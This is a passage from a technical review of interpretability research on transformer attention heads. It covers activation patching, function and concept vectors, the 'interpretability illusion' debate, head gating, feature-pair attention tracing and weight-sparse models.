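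This is less surprising given that the head is in the first layer. It receives only the prompt's tokens, before any other layer has processed them, so its output can hardly reflect an interpretation of the question.

### The other heads

The table shows heads where restoring the output at the prompt's tokens repaired most of the damage. The last column shows how much the transfer changed the log-probability of the source prompt's answer.

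| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired | Change after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8.1 | 95% | +0.126 |

Most of these transfers did nothing or moved the answer the wrong way. Mistral's head 8.1 had a small positive effect, but a control with the same computation moved the scores about as much.

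These failures show that a head can have the first three properties without the fourth. They are weaker evidence that heads in general can't carry a computation, because these heads weren't selected for distinguishing one operation from another. A head that matters equally for adding and subtracting hours would be selected, but there is no reason to expect that moving its output to another prompt would change one operation into the other.

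Decodability has the same weakness. Probes on the selected heads usually identified the kind of question, such as dates or digits, with 76–93% accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the kinds at least as well. Probes sometimes failed to identify the specific operation. On Mistral's head 8.1, a probe identified the requested comparison only 4% of the time, while guessing among the five options would give 20%, so moving that head's output was unlikely to transfer the comparison.

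Quirke ran the transfer test with all its controls on only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations. These cover every model and task, but each task had 25 questions with fixed wording, and many of the results for heads have no confidence intervals.

### Filling a gap and overriding an instruction

A negative result is weak evidence if the method couldn't have detected a transferable state, so Quirke tested the method by adding a function vector to Qwen's residual stream on prompts that didn't fully specify the task. The success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800, but the same vector never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. This check shows that the method can supply a missing task, but not that it can override a stated one, as the head transfers required.

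Quirke also trained a tiny transformer to add and subtract, three times from different starting points. In one of the three runs, the model formed a compact state for the requested operation. Changing that state made the model perform the other operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random change. So overriding is possible in principle, but the state was in a toy model's residual stream, not the output of a head in a large model.

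A further test in Qwen used expressions of the form (a ± b) × c. A probe easily classified the inner operation as addition or subtraction. But adding the corresponding direction to the residual stream produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials, both from addition to subtraction and the reverse, and one of these two changes barely affected the output. With 32 trials each, the true success rate could be as high as 11%.

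Quirke doesn't rule out that models have a portable state for choosing a computation. Such a state could exist in MLPs, the residual stream, combinations of heads that the study didn't test, or larger models.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, moved a rule from one prompt to another through attention heads. The prompts used patterns of arbitrary words in which the third word repeats either the first ("lamp river lamp") or the second ("lamp river river"). Given only two words and no examples, Gemma 2 2B repeated the first word 1% of the time. This rose to 56% when Wessel patched in the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads from a prompt with ten examples of the first-word rule. Patching from examples of the second-word rule raised repetition of the second word from 8% to 73%. Patching random heads had almost no effect for the first-word rule.

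The prompt with examples ended in the same two words as the target, so the patch might have carried the answer instead of the rule. To test this, Wessel also used source prompts that shared no words with the target, and patched only the heads thought to carry the rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the first rule reached 36% with these prompts, compared with 39% when the words matched. In Gemma, the prompts without shared words gave 73% of the gain from matching ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) proposes a similar check for step-by-step reasoning. It moves head activity between different problems, so that the numbers in one problem can't explain a benefit.

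Two differences help reconcile these results with Quirke's. Wessel's short prompts stated no rule, so the patch only had to supply one, not override one. Wessel also found the rule-carrying heads by patching between the two rules, which selects heads that distinguish those rules, as the later test requires. Researchers also found the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small by patching, and patching those heads came closer to overriding the prompt, since it made the model prefer the wrong name.

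### Patches that open an unused pathway

A head's whole output contains many things besides the information of interest, as the clock example shows, so researchers can try replacing only the relevant part. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that copying a state's component along it from one prompt to another produces the desired answer. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this copying can produce the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

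They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second is always zero, although changing it could affect the output. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5.

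| What the patch replaces | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction midway between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching either unit alone has no effect, but patching along the direction between them has the full intended effect. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and writes part of it into the second, where it can change the output.

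Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small's name task. They trained directions in an MLP and in the residual stream to carry the order of the two names, then measured how much patching each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. They also removed the part of each direction that should have no effect on later computation. In the MLP, this is the part that the output matrix maps to zero, and in the residual stream, it is the part that doesn't change the name movers' queries.

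| What the patch replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 124% |
| Trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| Trained direction without the ignored part | 14% | 128% |

The residual stream direction passes both checks, since replacing the whole state or removing the ignored part gives a similar result, while the MLP direction fails both. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding an effective direction in the MLP is weak evidence of what the trained MLP does.

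This could also explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can insert a fact at layers where tracing finds no sign of it. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to changing an MLP's activity along one direction, which can activate an unused pathway in the same way.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions. The MLP patch changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also show that the check can reject a correct explanation. In the three-unit network, removing the ignored part of the third unit's direction lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, even though that unit does carry the signal.

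Wu and colleagues' experiments show that a head can fail a transfer test because it carries only part of the information. No single head in layer 8 of GPT-2 small had a direction that could switch the name, and the two most important heads together switched it less than 20% of the time. A direction in the layer's whole attention output switched it about 48% of the time.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part of a state can have more effect than the whole. They prove that for small changes, if one splits a state into perpendicular parts:

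effect of the whole ≈ effect of one part + effect of the rest

In the MLP of the name task, the rest must therefore contribute roughly −55 points, because 47 − 55 is −8. A training objective that always rewards a larger effect will favour parts whose effect is normally offset by other parts, because it can leave those other parts out. In one sentiment task, the trained direction in the last state of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training to match the effect of replacing the input instead brought the trained effect close to that target across fourteen models.

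Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of patching any trained part of a state with the effect of patching the whole state. Even the successful direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole-state patch (141% against 124%), so exceeding that reference doesn't make a direction meaningless, but the extra effect isn't evidence for the direction. Quirke's head transfers avoid this problem because they replaced whole outputs, but they also carried over irrelevant content.

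### Helpful, harmful and irrelevant heads

All these tests treat a head's role as something that can be established while the other heads stay as they are. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjust all the heads together instead. They multiply each head's output by a gate g between 0 and 1, and train the gates while leaving the model's weights alone:

loss = −log p(correct text) − λ × Σ s(g)

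Here s(g) rises with the gate, up to a limit. They train the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a positive λ that gently pushes them open and once with a negative λ that pushes them shut. A head is helpful if its gate stays open both times, harmful if it stays shut both times, and irrelevant to the task if it opens with the positive λ and shuts with the negative one. As a check, they removed heads labelled helpful, which made the correct text less likely, and heads labelled harmful, which made it more likely.

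The labels depend heavily on the run. Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds. For each label, the table shows the percentage of heads in Llama 3.1 8B that received it in every run and the percentage that received it in at least one.

| Task | Helpful, every run | Helpful, at least one | Harmful, every run | Harmful, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
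| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

For syntax, the two "at least one" figures total 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of the heads received both labels at some point. Nam and colleagues conclude that many different sets of heads in a model can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. This complicates plans to improve a model by removing its harmful heads. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same gates to look for heads behind confident errors, and it would need to check that those heads remain harmful across runs.

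The gates give more useful results when they contrast two versions of a task. Nam and colleagues trained them to preserve Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's ability to follow written instructions while destroying its ability to infer a task from examples, and vice versa. They trained on five tasks and tested on a sixth, leaving out each task in turn. The targeted ability failed on the new task, while the other ability survived well in three of the six tasks in one direction and four in the other. On plurals, for example, gates trained to preserve learning from examples reduced accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to zero. With gates trained to preserve instruction-following, however, accuracy with instructions still fell to 21%.

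This forecast about new tasks succeeded, and it fits the earlier finding that instructions and examples rely on partly different function vector heads. But we can't tell from the gates what any head computes.

### Heads that drive an answer and heads that represent its concept

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vector heads with heads that represent a task the same way in every format, and so might be expected to work best for transfer. It tested four Llama and Qwen models on seven relations, such as antonyms and causes, each in three formats: English examples, examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

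They scored function vector heads by patching, the usual method. To find what they call concept vector heads, they measured how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts. A head scores high if its outputs are similar for prompts with the same relation, even when the prompts differ in format.

The top 20 heads on each of the two scores had between zero and four heads in common, depending on the model. The lists overlap more further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 heads on each score had 28 in common, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

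To compare their effects, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations. For "salty", the model gave the French translation a higher probability than the antonym "sweet", which got only 2%. They then added antonym vectors, one built from each kind of head. The table shows which token's probability rose most, and by how many percentage points.

| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector heads | Concept vector heads |
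|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French examples | "su", probably the start of "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector carries its original format along with the relation, much as Quirke's clock patch carried the context of its source prompt. The concept vector carries only the relation, and the format comes from the new prompt. The concept vector had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples, so it seems able to strengthen a relation that is already present but not to introduce one.

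Patching single heads between formats again identified function vector heads and none of the top concept vector heads. The transfer worked much better in some directions than in others. Patching a single head raised the right answer's probability by up to 0.41 from French examples to English ones, but by at most 0.01 from French examples to multiple choice.

A follow-up suggests that concept vector heads matter more than these patching results imply. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed heads from 17 models and tested them on completing patterns such as AAABAAA. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads did. For concept vector heads, the extra loss reached 20.7 points, with about a fifth of all heads removed. Patching one head at a time can miss a contribution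 that many heads share.

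## Explaining attention by features instead of whole heads

When Quirke moved a head's output from one clock question to another, general content from the first prompt seemed to come with it. A whole head may be too large a unit for some explanations, because one head can do several unrelated jobs, or too small, if several heads share one job. Researchers have therefore tried to explain attention with smaller parts that can be combined across heads.

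### Several jobs in one head, and one job across several heads

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on a wide range of text. Earlier work had described one head in an early layer as measuring line width, because it attends from each line break to a previous one. They found that it also attends from later to earlier pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and between the two tokens of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in "1776". The head's queries, keys and outputs each form separate clusters for these three behaviours, so the head probably has three separate functions.

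Even for this simple head, the description didn't fully predict its behaviour. The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and the examples suggested that the head handles all of them. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

The opposite problem is attention superposition, in which several heads share a job that isn't clear from any one of them. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a stand-in for an attention layer, built from many small units that could each use any mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they limited each unit to one head's pattern, the stand-in usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy. They regard this as moderate evidence for attention superposition, but redundant heads that do the same job with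 slightly different patterns could produce a similar result. A year later, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example in a real language model.

### Features and sparse dictionaries

A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that stands for a recognisable concept, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". A sparse dictionary is a large set of such directions, learned from the model's activity on a lot of text. It approximates the residual stream x at a token as a sum:

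x = Σ aᵢfᵢ + b + error

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ is the feature's strength at this token, and b is a constant vector. Training penalises the error and the total strength of the features, so most strengths are zero. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

A feature's name can make it sound more general than it is. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". Many features seemed to mean "say 'during'", but none was active on all twelve.

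Ameisen and colleagues used features to trace how a model reaches an answer. They trained a variant of the sparse dictionary to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs, then drew a graph of how strongly each active feature affected the others on a given prompt. They fixed all attention weights at their values from the original run so that these effects would simply add up. The graph therefore shows what information moves between tokens, but not why a head attended to one token instead of another.

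This omission matters for a prompt such as "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph showed that Haiku answered "Sally" because of the earlier "Sally", but it didn't show that Haiku attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues say the omission made their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

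Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and each of these comes from a residual stream vector that the dictionary can write as a sum of features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ cⱼ wᵢⱼ + terms involving the constants and errors

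Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the token that attends, cⱼ is the strength of feature j at the token it may attend to, and wᵢⱼ is a number fixed by the head's query and key matrices. In an invented example, two features have strengths of 2 and 3 and their pair has a weight of 0.5, so the pair adds 3 to the score. Without the pair's contribution, the attended token's softmax weight before rescaling would be smaller by a factor of e³, or about 20. If that token had 80% of the head's attention, its share would drop to about 17%.

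Kamath and colleagues also measured how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, which shows which heads' scores to examine. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they found two steps:

1. At "Sally", heads in which a "first name" feature matches a "title before a name" feature attend back to "Aunt". They write a feature at "Sally" that marks it as the name of an aunt.
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" for two reasons. They look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular.

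To test the second step, the researchers reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys of the relevant heads, so the information available for copying stayed the same. Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change about 3–10% of the heads to get this result. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough, so other heads had probably been compensating, as in GPT-2 small's name-picking circuit.

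In another example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question says red. Some heads attend from the colour word to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they don't. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in the first group and lowers it in the second, while "red" and "banana" has the opposite effect. The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

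The researchers then weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, without changing the text. Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23" in the expected way, which suggests that their role extends beyond colours.

These interventions are good evidence about the prompts tested, since they produced specific changes in the answer through a specific part of the score. But they are case studies that the researchers chose, with no success rate over a large set of new prompts.

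The method also explains attention scores but not attention weights, because a token's weight depends on the scores of all the other tokens as well as its own. The researchers left the role of word order in the "Aunt Sally" prompt for later work. In a multiple-choice question, they found that heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, but errors in the dictionary prevented them from tracing how the model assigns that feature to an answer.

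The number of feature pairs is another obstacle. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) used dictionaries of 24,576 features for GPT-2 small, which gives about 600 million possible pairs. Only a few features are active at any one token, so explaining a single attention score is manageable, but finding a rule that holds for all texts is much harder.

### Forecasting where a head attends

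Luger and colleagues used feature pairs and other tools to look for such general rules. One head in the middle layers of Haiku attended between places, people and teams in ways that were hard to interpret. After trying their own sentences, the researchers suspected that the head tends not to attend between things that belong together. They tested this on 185 sentences of the form "… are all cities in …", each listing four cities from the named country and one from elsewhere. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with 20% expected by chance.

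The rule also helped explain a puzzling case in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features related to Zambia at that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", so that the countries matched, attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27.

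These predictions of a head's attention succeeded, but they don't show what Haiku will write. The rule is also incomplete, because many examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit it.

A head that Kamath and colleagues had studied on multiple-choice questions also helped with labelling sentiment and with dialogue, apparently by finding and copying content that the model had marked as relevant. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The researchers think the head is doing one general job in all these cases, but their description of that job is still too vague to test against new text.

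### Separate directions within a head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, divided heads without training a dictionary. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, splits a matrix into perpendicular directions. Applied to the combined query and key matrices of a GPT-2 small head, it turns the score into a sum of only 64 terms:

score = (1/√d) Σₖ σₖ (x · uₖ)(y · vₖ)

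Here x and y are the residual streams at the attending token and the token it may attend to, each with an extra entry for constants. The vectors uₖ and vₖ are the kth pair of directions, and σₖ is the pair's fixed strength. Ahmad and colleagues did the same for the matrices that write a head's output and for those of the MLPs. They then trained a mask to keep as few directions as possible while the model's predictions stayed close to the original.

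| Task | Directions kept | Same prediction as full model | Accuracy, masked / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right name | 8.7% | 77% | 70% / 79% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3.2% | 86% | 75% / 77% |
| Giving a larger number | 4.8% | 33% | – |

The chosen directions preserved the model's predictions much better than random directions or those with the largest σₖ. But the evidence that the model needs so few directions is weaker for the number task, where the masked model usually gave a different answer. Requiring the same answer may be too strict there, since many numbers can be correct.

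In head 9.6, a name mover, one direction separated names from actions such as "went". Another responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention. The largest direction responded 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token as to later ones, which may reflect an attention sink. These descriptions come from observing activity, so they don't show how much each direction affects which name the head selects.

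The paper does report one successful intervention, in which changing the strength of a direction that favours "he" or "she" reversed the model's choice of pronoun every time. The intervention controlled one word in a small model. It may be weak evidence of how the model normally chooses a pronoun, since a direction that directly raises the logit of "she" would have this effect however the model made the choice.

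### Sorting attention patterns automatically

Studying heads by hand is slow, so Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated attention patterns as images in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They trained a vision model to fill in hidden parts of the patterns from StarCoder2, a family of programming models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They used the vision model's summary of each image to sort each head's patterns into groups. The groups have no names, but some resemble known types, such as the diagonal lines of induction heads.

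Katzy and colleagues tested whether these groups could predict StarCoder2's mistakes in completing Java code. For each task, they used 10,000 examples, half of which the model had completed correctly. A classifier given only the group that each head's pattern belonged to was right 55–70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on predicting the end of a line. The groups therefore predicted the behaviour of an intact model on realistic text, but only weakly. To be useful, the classifier would also have to do better than a prediction based on how much probability the model gave its own answer.

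They also removed the heads that mattered most to the classifier. On line endings, removing a small number of heads from the largest model gave a net gain of up to 271 correct answers out of 2,000, or 13.6%. The model had originally got half of these examples wrong, so the gain would probably be smaller for a model that rarely makes mistakes. But removing too many heads from the smallest model, which has 720, made every correct answer wrong. This took 100 to 400 heads, depending on the task and on how the researchers chose them.

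The gains don't confirm the classifier's account of the heads, because removing heads associated with correct answers could help, as could removing heads associated with mistakes. Katzy and colleagues suggest that competing circuits interfere with one another, but they did not test this. They describe the method as a way to find heads worth studying in more detail.

### Models trained to have few connections

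Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the model instead of the method of analysis. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each part of the model could interact with few others. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the model mean-ablated. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

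One circuit uses just nine connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP produces one signal for whether a token is a quotation mark and another for whether the mark is single or double. A later head uses the first signal in its keys, so it attends to the opening mark, and the second in its values, so it copies the type.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. With a cut-off of 0.2, for example, two open brackets among 8 tokens give an average of 0.25, which correctly indicates a nested list, while one among 8 gives 0.125. But two among 40 give only 0.05, so this mechanism predicts that the model will close a long nested list with one bracket instead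 of two.

The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and it did. They derived both predictions from a mechanism, and both correctly forecast what intact models write on inputs unlike those used to find that mechanism. These are among the clearest successes of this kind, though the task is very simple.

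To apply the approach to an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with learned maps that translate activity between the two. They changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, where the probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change on another task, choosing between a colon and a new line, had a weaker effect.

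Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and explaining each one took about a day. Even the bracket circuit has hundreds of connections to the rest of the model that the explanation doesn't cover. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so the researchers think it infeasible to fully explain a leading model this way. They propose training sparse counterparts for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal.
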